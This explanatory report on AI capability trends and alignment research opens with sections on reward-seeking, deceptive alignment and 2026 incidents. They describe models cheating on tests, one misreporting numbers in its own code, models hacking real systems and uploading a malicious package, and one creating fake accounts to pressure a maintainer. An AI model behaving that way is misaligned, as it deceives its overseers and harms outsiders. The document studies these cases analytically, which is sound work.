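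Deceptive alignment requires this kind of reasoning. In Højmark and Newman's examples, GLM-5.3 seemed to be protecting what it took to be its developers' goals. Their best guess is that the habit grew out of reward-seeking during RL. If so, a concern with scores can develop into a concern with what happens after the episode, which training does not directly reward. But they based this guess on reading finished transcripts, so it is much less secure than the comparison between o3's checkpoints.

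Some researchers distrust this kind of evidence. In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, compare research on AI scheming with attempts in the 1970s to show that apes could master human language. They argue that the ape researchers credited the animals with too many human traits, relied too much on anecdotes and never set out a strong theory of what they were looking for. They recommend that scheming researchers avoid the same mistakes.

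This criticism applies to the GLM-5.3 transcripts, since a few striking passages can't show how common the reasoning is or how often it changes what the model does. It applies less to the contrastive study, which defines reward-seeking in terms of behaviour, compares matched copies of a model, and reports rates over hundreds of runs. The researchers say they cherry-picked the study's most quotable transcripts, but the main results don't depend on them.

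Such tests are promising but easy to over-interpret, as a small experiment from November 2026 shows. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a forum user put Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment designed to tempt it to cheat. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the user added a line to the start of the prompt that described the environment as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line made little difference to Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it.

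The newer model may have inferred that a benchmark of behaviour would penalise cheating, which would be reward-seeking. It may also have taken the line as a hint about what the user wanted. peralice calls the work, which covers a single environment, very tentative. peralice also dropped the post's original title, which called Fable 5.2 "Very, Very Paranoid", after a commenter's reply cast doubt on that description.

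The same post shows how easily a test can make a model look more honest than it is. Fable 5.2 cheated in only about 10% of runs across a wider set of environments, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5.5, which had the next lowest rate. At first peralice thought the automatic graders had flagged even these few cases by mistake, but on closer inspection found that the model had misreported the numbers in its own code, in ways that made a real difference to what its solutions did.

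### Steady errors and inconsistent ones

If training produces misaligned goals, a model should fail by repeatedly pursuing the same wrong outcome. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) considers the alternative that models fail mostly by being inconsistent. It builds on Sohl-Dickstein's 2023 proposal that more intelligent entities tend to behave less coherently, so a single goal describes their behavior less well.

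The study splits a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Error-incoherence is the share of a model's error that comes from variance rather than bias. If a model answers the same multiple-choice question a hundred times and picks the same wrong answer every time, its error is all bias. If its answers scatter across the options, much of the error is variance. Failures that are mostly bias look like the pursuit of a wrong goal, while failures that are mostly variance look more like industrial accidents. In a synthetic environment, variance came to make up most of the error as models grew larger.

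If this holds for leading agents, it weakens the idea that they pursue one stable aim in everything they do. Inconsistent agents could still do a lot of damage, but they would be unlikely to carry out a harmful plan over many steps or to coordinate with copies of themselves.

The same arithmetic applies to the promise test. If a kept promise scores 0 and a broken one scores 1, and p is the share of runs in which the model breaks its promise, then bias² is p² and the variance is p(1 − p), with 0 as the right answer. These add up to p, so the error-incoherence is 1 − p. For the late checkpoint, it is 13% when the documents describe a grader that rewards finishing the task, and 91% when they describe one that rewards honesty. The same model's promise-breaking looks like consistent lying in the first condition and occasional error in the second, though the conditions differ only in what the model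 has learned about its grader.

The measure has a limit, because it counts any yes-or-no failure that happens in fewer than half of the runs as mostly variance. A model that deliberately sabotaged one job in twenty would have an error-incoherence of 95%. If it sabotaged every job that nobody was watching and no others, its behaviour would be perfectly consistent, but averaging over all jobs would hide this. A high figure is therefore good evidence against a goal that the model pursues everywhere, but weak evidence against one that it pursues only in certain conditions.

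### The 2026 incidents

During tests in 2026, several models took real actions that nobody wanted. There are at least three possible explanations. A model might be reckless, pursuing its assigned task with too little regard for harm. It might be reward-seeking, trying to get a high score. Or it might have an independent goal that serves neither the task nor the score.

These explanations predict different behaviour. A reckless agent should leave a system alone once it no longer needs it for the task. A reward-seeker should behave better once it learns that the grader penalises harm, even if the task stays the same. An agent with an independent goal should sometimes do things that help with neither the task nor the reward, such as secretly keeping access to a system after the work is finished.

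The clearest case of apparent reward-seeking comes from tests of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, before the model's release in June. Højmark and colleagues report that METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same type of scaffold. The model used its intermediate submissions to find out about a task's hidden tests. Knowing the hidden tests helps an agent score well but does not help whoever needs the work done, so recklessness on the task is a poor explanation. The behaviour could, however, reflect a habit of cheating rather than reward-seeking.

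Anthropic disclosed four more serious cases between July and September and discussed them in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Their instructions said the setting was simulated, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the internet. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned because the models pursued their tasks recklessly and discounted evidence that their surroundings were real.

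Recklessness explains these four cases best. The models were doing roughly what the tests required, but against real targets. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment. This is only slight evidence against an independent goal, because a model that thinks it is in a simulation has no reason to hide what it does. Reward-seeking remains possible, since a model that expects a high score for a successful break-in has a reason to discount signs that the target is real. OpenAI has also disclosed that its agents got out of a test environment and hacked other systems, according to a Reuters account of a Bloomberg report in December.

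A case at the UK AI Security Institute is more informative because the institute replayed it under different conditions. In a July test with internet access on and cybersecurity safeguards off, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute reports in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) that no harm resulted.

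In the replays, telling the model that the target was a real person with no connection to the test did not reduce the rate of attacks. When researchers asked it separately, the model often said that such an attack would be harmful. Ignorance of the harm therefore can't fully explain its behaviour. Neither can a belief that it was in a simulation, unless it disbelieved what it was told. The fake accounts were meant to deceive someone, which also sets this case apart from the other four. Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

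This resembles the late o3 checkpoint, which broke its promise even though it recalled that the leadership wanted honesty. Either recklessness or reward-seeking could explain the behaviour, and neither the attack nor the deception requires a goal beyond succeeding in the test. Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays, but they also said more often that they were in a test. They may care more about the people they could harm, or they may have become better at recognising tests.

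The contrastive method could help show whether reward-seeking or recklessness better explains the incident. Researchers could train one copy of a model on documents in which graders penalise harm to outsiders while the developers care only about success, and another copy on documents in which these roles are reversed. They could then replay the incident with both. Reward-seeking would be the better explanation if the first copy attacked much less than the second, and recklessness would be if both attacked equally often, provided that both had absorbed the documents.

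## How fast agents are improving, and how that is measured

The more an agent can get done, the more its goals matter. The best-known measure of this ability is the time horizon, which METR introduced in March 2025. Zhengdong Wang, a Google DeepMind engineer, called METR's benchmark "many people's first introduction to the case that AI will be a big deal", according to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*.

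### How METR measures a time horizon

METR starts by timing professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, whom it pays to complete tasks as quickly as they can. They have about five years' experience on average. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the method, used 170 tasks and tested 12 leading models from 2019 to 2025. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. If three people finish in two, four and eight hours and a fourth gives up after ten, the task counts as four hours long.

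METR then gives the same tasks to an agent. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the agent attempts each task in six independent runs, each with a limit on time and tokens. A program scores the results, and several reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating and correct the scores. The final estimate depends heavily on those corrections when a model cheats as often as GPT-5.6 Sol did.

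The last step is to fit a curve that predicts success from task length:

P(success) = σ(k · ln(h / t))

Here, t is the length of the task, h is the 50% time horizon, k is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and σ is the same squeezing function that reward models use. When t equals h, the logarithm is 0 and the chance of success is 50%. The 80% horizon is the shorter task length at which the curve reaches 80%. Because the curve uses the logarithm of length, increasing a task from one hour to two counts as much as increasing it from ten hours to twenty.

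The time horizon measures task length by how long people take, though people often misread it as the time an agent can work alone. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so an agent with a two-hour horizon may finish a two-hour task in minutes. An agent also doesn't have an even chance of success on every task at its horizon. METR gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

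### What a 12-hour horizon implies

Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, according to Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. Suppose, for illustration, that its 80% horizon was 70 minutes. The odds of success at 80% are 4 to 1, so

k = ln 4 / ln(720 / 70) ≈ 0.59

and each doubling of task length cuts the odds of success by about a third. The whole curve follows from these two readings.

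| Length of task for a person | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 99% |
| 5 minutes | 95% |
| 70 minutes | 80% |
| 4 hours | 66% |
| 12 hours | 50% |
| 40 hours | 33% |
| 160 hours | 18% |

The top and bottom rows assume that the curve holds far outside the range of task lengths where METR has good data. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because measuring one would take a large number of very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could ruin the estimate. If one task in fifty were impossible because of a bug, no agent could reach 99% at any length. Still, the table shows that a 50% horizon is a poor guide to reliability. Someone who needs work to be right 95% of the time could leave this agent unchecked only on tasks of up to about five minutes.

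The 12-hour estimate is very uncertain. Cotra, who works at METR, gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours and does not take the specific number literally. METR's suite had few very long tasks, and METR had often estimated how long those tasks would take humans instead of measuring it.

### From seven months to less than four

METR first estimated in March 2025 that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* expanded the suite to 228 tasks and re-estimated the horizons of 14 models. The trend over the whole period stayed the same, but recent progress looked faster.

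| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth in a year at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| *Time Horizon 1.1*, from 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| *Time Horizon 1.1*, from 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| *Time Horizon 1.1*, from 2024 | 89 days | 17 times |
| November 2026 update | about 3.6 months | 10 times |

Part of the change in doubling time came from the new tasks. With the old suite, the doubling time since 2023 had been 165 days. The new tasks lowered the estimate for one version of GPT-4 by 57% and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%, which made the line between them steeper even though neither model had changed. METR thinks the new suite is better but says it probably measures a slightly different quantity.

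The new suite soon became too easy. METR had doubled the number of tasks that would take a person eight hours or more, but only to 31, and had timed people on just five of those. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) noted that the tasks behind the original calculation mostly took contractors eight hours or less. In January, Cotra had predicted a best horizon of about 24 hours at the end of 2026. Opus 4.6 reached half that within weeks, and by March Cotra considered the forecast much too conservative.

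In May, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, it warned that time-horizon measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. If an agent passes nearly every task, the curve can't show whether its horizon is 20 hours or 200. A month later, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and couldn't put an upper limit on its abilities. The results were consistent with steady progress along the existing trend. But on a more open-ended research task, the model chose poor measures of success and prioritized the wrong information. METR concluded that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks.

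METR's broader update of 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones. Faisal (2026), citing The Information, reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. A week is a quarter of the month-long standard for a highly capable agent. If the week is a 50% horizon, as METR's headline figures usually are, the models succeed at tasks of that length only about half the time, which few people would call reliable.

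### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The research group Epoch AI measures progress without timing anyone. Its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines scores from dozens of benchmarks into a single number for each model. Benchmarks differ in difficulty, and few models have taken all of them, so a simple average would favour models that had taken the easy ones. Epoch instead fits a curve much like METR's:

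expected score of model m on benchmark b = σ(a_b · (C_m − D_b))

C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, and a_b is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. Epoch estimates all three from the scores. When models have been tested on two benchmarks, their scores show how much harder one is than the other, which lets Epoch compare models that have never been tested on the same benchmark.

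Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 140 and an a_b of 0.1. A model with a capability of 140 should score 50%, one at 150 should score 73%, one at 160 should score 88% and one at 170 should score 95%. The last ten points of capability add only 7 percentage points because scores are already close to 100%. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 160 and the same a_b, the models at 160 and 170 would differ by 23 percentage points. Adding harder benchmarks therefore lets the index keep rising after the older ones saturate.

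The formula uses only differences between capability and difficulty, so the scale's zero point and unit are arbitrary. When Epoch launched the index in 2025, it set both by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150. METR's horizon is easier to interpret because its unit is an hour of human work. The index draws on many more tests, but it shares their bias towards questions that a program can mark.

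### How agents do on real work

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) has the most detailed figures on work that people actually needed done. It estimates how often agents completed, without human intervention, tasks that OpenAI's researchers had delegated to them. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives the main results.

| Time the task would take a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
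|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

These figures are much lower than METR's horizons would suggest, but they rose quickly. A rough estimate using METR's type of curve puts the 50% horizon at about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October, which is a doubling about every five months, close to METR's rate. This estimate treats the first row as tasks of about 2.8 hours and the second as tasks of about 5.7 hours, the geometric midpoint of each range.

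The same calculation puts the 80% horizon between ten and twenty minutes in both months. In October, success fell less steeply as tasks got longer, so the agents had improved more on long tasks than the 80% horizon shows. This estimate is only a rough guide because it extends the curve well below the two-hour tasks in the table, but it suggests that agents' ability to attempt longer jobs improved much faster than their reliability on short ones.

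The mix of tasks also changed between March and October, so some of the rise may come from researchers getting better at choosing what to delegate. The effect could be large because success rates vary so much by type of task. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running finished models). If a workload contained only these two types of task, and the share of checks rose from a quarter to a half, overall success would rise from about 39% to 52% with no improvement in the agents. The changing mix could also hide some improvement, since researchers who trust their agents more may give them harder tasks.

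Long research projects also depend on judgment. An agent that can't recognise better work can't reliably choose between two drafts or notice that its approach has failed. Automatic tests can make up for this in programming, but nobody has such a test for whether a research report picked out the right finding.

METR's November update included tasks that depend on such judgment. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems and METR's researchers scored the designs. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) quotes METR as saying that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 are "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. The article, which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, adds that METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and Faisal writes that no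 model cleared the bar. METR's phrase is more favourable than either account, but even a borderline pass is a long way from dependable research judgment. In another task, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

In interviews, OpenAI researchers also complained about their agents' weak research judgment and about "AI slop", though their accounts suggest some improvement. They credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that the interviews covered, but said Codex had helped produce key insights about pretraining for GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released less than three months later.

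### Naam's critique and the replies

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam (2026) argues that the gap between benchmarks and real work is large enough to discredit the famous charts. He converts models' ECI scores into METR-style time horizons and compares these with data from inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the benchmark-based horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's for the same models. When he instead uses the best model available on 1 September, the benchmark-based horizon is 26.7 hours. That is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's, which implies internal horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes.

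Naam blames the way people build benchmarks. A test that a program can mark needs a clear goal and a definite answer, so benchmarks leave out much of what makes real work hard. METR largely agrees, warning on its method page that agents do worse on messier tasks and that their results drop substantially when people judge the whole piece of work.

Naam lists three objections to his argument: that the ECI may be the wrong measure, that Anthropic may be far ahead of the companies in his data, and that some tasks people delegate may be impossible.

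The first objection has some merit, because converting an index score into hours adds error, especially for models beyond METR's reliable range. But for models within that range, METR's intervals typically extend about a factor of two in each direction. The conversion error would have to be far larger than that to explain a factor of 33.

Anthropic's position can't explain the gap either. Naam compares OpenAI's and Google's models with their own benchmark results, and a rival's stronger model wouldn't make them any better at work. The objection matters more to the question of how capable the best agents are. Naam criticises Anthropic for publishing less than OpenAI, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

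Impossible tasks could explain much more. METR screens its tasks to remove broken ones, but suppose 15% of delegated tasks can't be done as described, perhaps because the data don't exist or the idea behind the experiment is wrong. An agent would then have to succeed at 94% of the possible tasks to succeed at 80% of all tasks. On the curve for Opus 4.6 above, the success rate is 80% at 70 minutes and 94% at about seven, so the same agent's 80% horizon would look about ten times shorter.

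Some of the rest could come from whose working time is used to measure a task. METR times people who are new to a project, and says that a two-hour task in its suite is one that a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours. An employee who knows the code might need only 20 minutes, so if an agent did the task, the employer would count it as 20 minutes of work where METR would count two hours.

Together, these two effects could produce a gap as large as the one Naam found, even if agents did equally well on both kinds of task. Nobody has measured how much each effect contributes. His practical conclusion is still right, because employers care how often delegated work gets done, and a benchmark horizon of several hours is a poor guide to that.

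Naam also argues that the gap is growing, since OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the benchmarks imply. A constant share of impossible tasks would not explain this, because it would shorten every internal horizon by the same factor without slowing their growth. Changes in what people delegate might explain the slower growth, and so might a real lag in reliability. The 50% horizon calculated from OpenAI's figures grew at close to the benchmark rate, so the evidence for slow progress depends heavily on using the 80% horizon.

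### Whether capability has a scale

Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, makes a more basic objection. Claims that AI is improving exponentially, or that a new model is a big leap, require an interval scale, on which each unit represents the same amount of change, as degrees Celsius do for temperature. Lewis argues that capability has no such scale, and that every available measure may distort it.

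Suppose four successive models have ECI scores of 130, 140, 150 and 160, so progress looks steady. If each ten points doubles the time horizon, their horizons might be one, two, four and eight hours, and progress seems to be accelerating. If we instead measure the chance of completing a one-hour task, and k is 0.59, their success rates are 50%, 60%, 69% and 77%, and progress seems to be slowing down. All three measures rank the models in the same order, and none is the true measure of capability.

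The time horizon is still meaningful despite Lewis's objection. Hours of human work are real units, and people can check a claim like "the 50% horizon on these tasks doubled in four months." But a doubled horizon doesn't imply that agents became twice as capable. Going from a one-week horizon to a two-week one might require only a little more persistence, or it might require an ability to form new research plans that shorter tasks never tested.

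Researchers can also avoid the problem by asking whether agents can reliably complete month-long research projects. They could answer this by giving agents such projects and checking the results, without deciding how much more capable one agent is than another. They would need a trustworthy scale only to predict when agents will reach that threshold.

### Claims that survive a change of measure

Agents are improving quickly, by several measures, on software and machine learning tasks with checkable results. *WeirdML Time Horizons*, which used a different benchmark from METR's and had language models estimate how long tasks would take humans, found that time horizons doubled about every five months between June 2023 and February 2026. On the freelance projects of the Remote Labor Index, Claude's score more than doubled between Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2, about two months apart. In November, METR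 (2026) called Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks. METR based this mainly on information from Anthropic and on a version of the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible.

The improvement also appears when people use the models. In a pilot for METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make a fine-tuning script run faster, using either Claude Fable 5 or Opus 4.6, assigned at random. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times between models released about four months apart. The pilot covered only one task, and success on it is easy to measure by timing the script.

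A doubling time of a few months is also fairly robust for such tasks. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version, but the horizons themselves were less robust. Counting people's failed attempts raised them by 28–47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

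Doubling times are more reliable because a proportional error cancels out. If METR overestimated every human time by a factor of two, horizons of four and eight hours should be two and four, which is still one doubling. An error that grows with task length would not cancel. ErnestScribbler could not rule out that METR had assigned more skilled people to harder tasks. If so, the long tasks would be harder than their recorded times imply, and progress would be faster than METR's estimate.

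Claims about agents' level of ability are much less robust. "Agents can do a week's work" might be true of well-specified programming tasks at a 50% success rate, but the figure is about 12 minutes for OpenAI's delegated work at an 80% success rate. Neither figure is wrong, but quoting either without the type of task and success rate will mislead readers by a factor of hundreds.

Current evidence on research judgment can only rank models. Newer models design better evaluations than older ones did, but the ratings "clearly below the bar" and "borderline above the bar" have no units, so nobody can calculate a doubling time from them. The standard for a highly capable agent requires both judgment and reliability over a month of work. Agents are improving at both, but from a lower level than their headline time horizons suggest and at a rate that current measurements can't determine precisely.

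## Whether the pace will hold or speed up

If METR's trend continues, agents will reach a one-month time horizon within a year or two. METR can measure 50% horizons reliably up to about 16 hours, and the best models reached that limit around May 2026. A working month of 160 hours is ten times as long, or 3.3 doublings away. That would take 12 months at the recent rate of one doubling every 3.6 months, and 23 months at the older rate of one every seven months.

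An agent with a 50% horizon of one month still fails at half of its month-long tasks. In the earlier illustration based on Claude Opus 4.6, the 80% horizon was about a tenth of the 50% horizon. If that ratio holds, an agent needs a 50% horizon of about ten working months to complete 80% of month-long tasks.

| Success rate on month-long tasks | Doublings needed | Date at 3.6 months each | Date at seven months each |
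|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.3 | May 2027 | April 2028 |
| 80% | 6.7 | May 2028 | Spring 2030 |
| 95% | 10.5 | Mid-2029 | Mid-2032 |

All three rows have dates before the end of 2029 at the recent rate, but only the first does at the older rate. The last row's dates are very speculative because it requires a 50% horizon of nearly 12 working years, far longer than any task METR has timed. All the dates apply mainly to software tasks that a program can check.

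### What could slow progress down

Developers have recently gained a lot by using more compute for reinforcement learning (RL), but they can't keep raising its share of their total compute. Suppose a developer uses 1% of its training compute for RL, and each year increases that amount tenfold and its total training compute 3.5-fold. RL's share is then 3% after one year, 8% after two, 23% after three and 67% after four. In the fifth year RL would need more compute than the developer has, and from then on it could grow only as fast as the total.

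The early 2026 essay *METR Time Horizons* predicted on these grounds that progress would slow during 2026 and return to seven-month doublings in 2027. By November the 50% horizon showed no such slowdown. The 80% horizon may have slowed, however. One reader of the essay pointed out that it had risen quickly while companies were scaling up RL, then returned to its earlier slope after o3. In OpenAI's figures on delegated work, reliability also improved more slowly than the ability to attempt long jobs.

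Researchers still dispute whether RL mainly draws out abilities that models already have. If it does, the gains from RL would run out sooner. Suppose a pretrained model solves a problem in 2% of its attempts, which gives it an 87% chance of solving it at least once in 100 attempts. RL might raise its success rate on the first attempt to 90%, which is very useful, but the model could already solve the problem. If the model never solved it, an algorithm like GRPO would have nothing to reinforce.

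This distinction matters less for long tasks, because they consist of many steps. An agent that gets each of 20 steps right 70% of the time completes the task in fewer than one attempt in a thousand. At 95% per step, it succeeds in 36% of attempts. Training that only makes familiar steps more reliable can therefore make a practically impossible task feasible. Once the agent sometimes succeeds, further RL can reinforce those successes.

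Tasks without automatic checks are a more serious obstacle. RL is hard to apply where success is vague or slow to confirm, and Newsroom America gives the example of choosing a new research direction. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), Epoch AI tested six models on tasks from its own work. None of them, including the two that lead Epoch AI's capabilities index, met the standard it expects of employees.

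Weak judgment could hold agents back no matter how well they write code. If a month-long project depends on ten judgments and any mistake ruins it, an agent that gets each judgment right 90% of the time will succeed in only about 35% of attempts. An agent can recover from some mistakes, but only if it notices them.

Slower growth in compute may slow AI progress. *METR Time Horizons* argues that companies can't keep expanding compute at the present rate much beyond 2030, because doing so would cost trillions of dollars. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) expected growth in both training compute and research staff to slow. This moved their projected dates for the step from fully automated coding to superintelligence six months to a year later.

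For now, leading AI companies have more money to spend. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that their revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025. It was growing at an annual rate of eightfold when Todd wrote in 2026.

In their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that change will also be slow because people and organisations are slow to adopt AI. A hospital that buys a capable agent still has to change its procedures and settle who is responsible for mistakes. Slow adoption would delay AI's effects on the economy, but it has little direct effect on time horizons, because METR tests the models itself. It could slow research by reducing AI companies' revenue, though Todd's figures show no sign of that yet. These companies also adopt their own models quickly,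 often before releasing them, and their own use matters most for the pace of AI research.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best evidence that AI is speeding up AI research comes from METR's November assessment of Anthropic. METR wanted to estimate AI R&D acceleration, the factor by which AI's contribution speeds up the development of better AI. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from August to October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic supplied free tokens. The data covered unreleased models, which METR did not ask to try.

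The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Most of METR's team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, but would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3.

The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that different assumptions about how hard the benchmark tasks are give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of them fit the data about equally well. This is the problem Lewis raised about scales of capability. "Twice as fast" depends on how far apart the index places an average model and a strong one, and the scores alone don't determine that distance.

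When METR included models from all developers, the factor fell to 1.4. METR suggests this may be because the index scored Anthropic's earlier models too low, which would make its later progress look too fast, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. Anthropic's progress was also fairly slow before late 2025, so part of the apparent acceleration may be a recovery from that.

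METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thinks that factors other than AI played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic staff disagreed about AI's share, and one told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that AI's share is below half. Researchers also need compute to run experiments, and this is separate from the compute that trains the finished model. If AI makes researchers more productive, Anthropic has a strong incentive to give them more of it. Tadepalli uses a model in which software progress is proportional to

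(labour)^0.55 × (experiment compute)^0.45

If labour and experiment compute both double, progress doubles, but doubling labour alone would multiply it by only 1.46. METR's finding about training compute doesn't rule this explanation out.

Outsiders can't check most of this because Anthropic redacted METR's key intermediate measures, its estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it wanted to protect information that could accelerate other developers. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed with many of METR's conclusions and acknowledged that the redactions made them harder to check. Before METR had reached any conclusion, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides compute between capabilities and safety.

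METR has at least been willing to contradict Anthropic. In May, METR (2026) agreed that Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of catastrophe through automated research, but found that the company's evidence did not establish this. In its public August report, Anthropic said that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. In the private version, it put the speedup at just under a factor of two, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that Anthropic's July models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

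### From doubled progress to ten times the labour

Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if AI has doubled the overall pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by far more, perhaps tenfold. Cotra did not work on METR's assessment or see the unredacted version.

The argument begins with the two sources of progress, which are more training compute and better algorithms. AI researchers speed up only the algorithms. If s is the share of earlier progress that came from algorithms, and overall progress becomes m times as fast, algorithmic progress must become

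1 + (m − 1)/s

times as fast. When m is 2, this gives 2.5 if algorithms accounted for two thirds of earlier progress, and 3 if they accounted for half. Cotra's estimate is also 2.5 to 3, which she widens to between 2 and 3 because both the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain.

Cotra assumes that labour and experiment compute are equally important for finding better algorithms, so progress is proportional to the square root of each. If experiment compute stays on its old trend, making progress 2 to 3 times faster requires 4 to 9 times the labour.

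The last step accounts for ideas getting harder to find. Faster progress uses up the easy improvements sooner, and the human workforce isn't growing any faster to compensate, so AI's contribution has to keep rising just to hold progress at its new rate. Cotra estimates, with a great deal of uncertainty, that the necessary gain after several months is about tenfold.

The result is sensitive to each assumption. The table below leaves out the last step and changes the others.

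| Overall speed-up due to AI | Algorithms' share of earlier progress | Experiment compute | Labour gain needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | Half | On its old trend | 9.0 times |
| 2.0 | Two thirds | On its old trend | 6.3 times |
| 2.0 | Two thirds | Twice its old trend | 3.1 times |
| 1.7 | Two thirds | On its old trend | 4.2 times |
| 1.4 | Two thirds | On its old trend | 2.6 times |

If Tadepalli is right about experiment compute, the third row is more accurate than the second, and researchers have sped up by about half as much as Cotra's method implies.

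Other researchers also disagree about how much labour it would take to double the overall pace of progress. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* estimates that it would take about five times as much, and that the AI Futures Project's model would require about eight times as much. Anthropic estimated that it would take around ten times the productivity gain it was then observing, which Redwood Research interprets as roughly 40 times the labour. Redwood Research thinks an increase that large would far more than double the pace.

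Cotra compares a tenfold gain in this sense to every researcher experiencing ten days for each day that passes outside. This differs from having ten times as many researchers, because a larger team would have to coordinate, and some members would have to wait for others to finish.

Cotra notes that the tenfold figure fits what Anthropic's staff report. In informal Slack polls in October, their average answer was that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster. These polls are weak support. Staff voted with emoji reactions, and METR, which called the polls very loose evidence, had already warned in its May review that surveys like this rarely give well-calibrated answers.

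Thomas Kwa, also at METR, calculated a much lower figure from researchers' output. Kwa (2026) started from Anthropic's statement that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. If researchers used to spend half their time coding, and AI helped with nothing else, the same kind of model gives a total gain of √8, or about 2.8. If AI-written code takes twice as many lines to do the same job, the gain falls to √4, or 2. Kwa warns that colleagues at METR disagree with these assumptions.

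The two estimates are closer than they look. Kwa's is for the spring and covers only help with coding, while Cotra's is for October and covers all of a researcher's work. Applying Cotra's first two steps to a labour gain of 2.8 gives an overall speed-up of 1.3 to 1.5. That is close to the 1.4 that METR found across all developers, and to the lower end of what it considered plausible for Anthropic.

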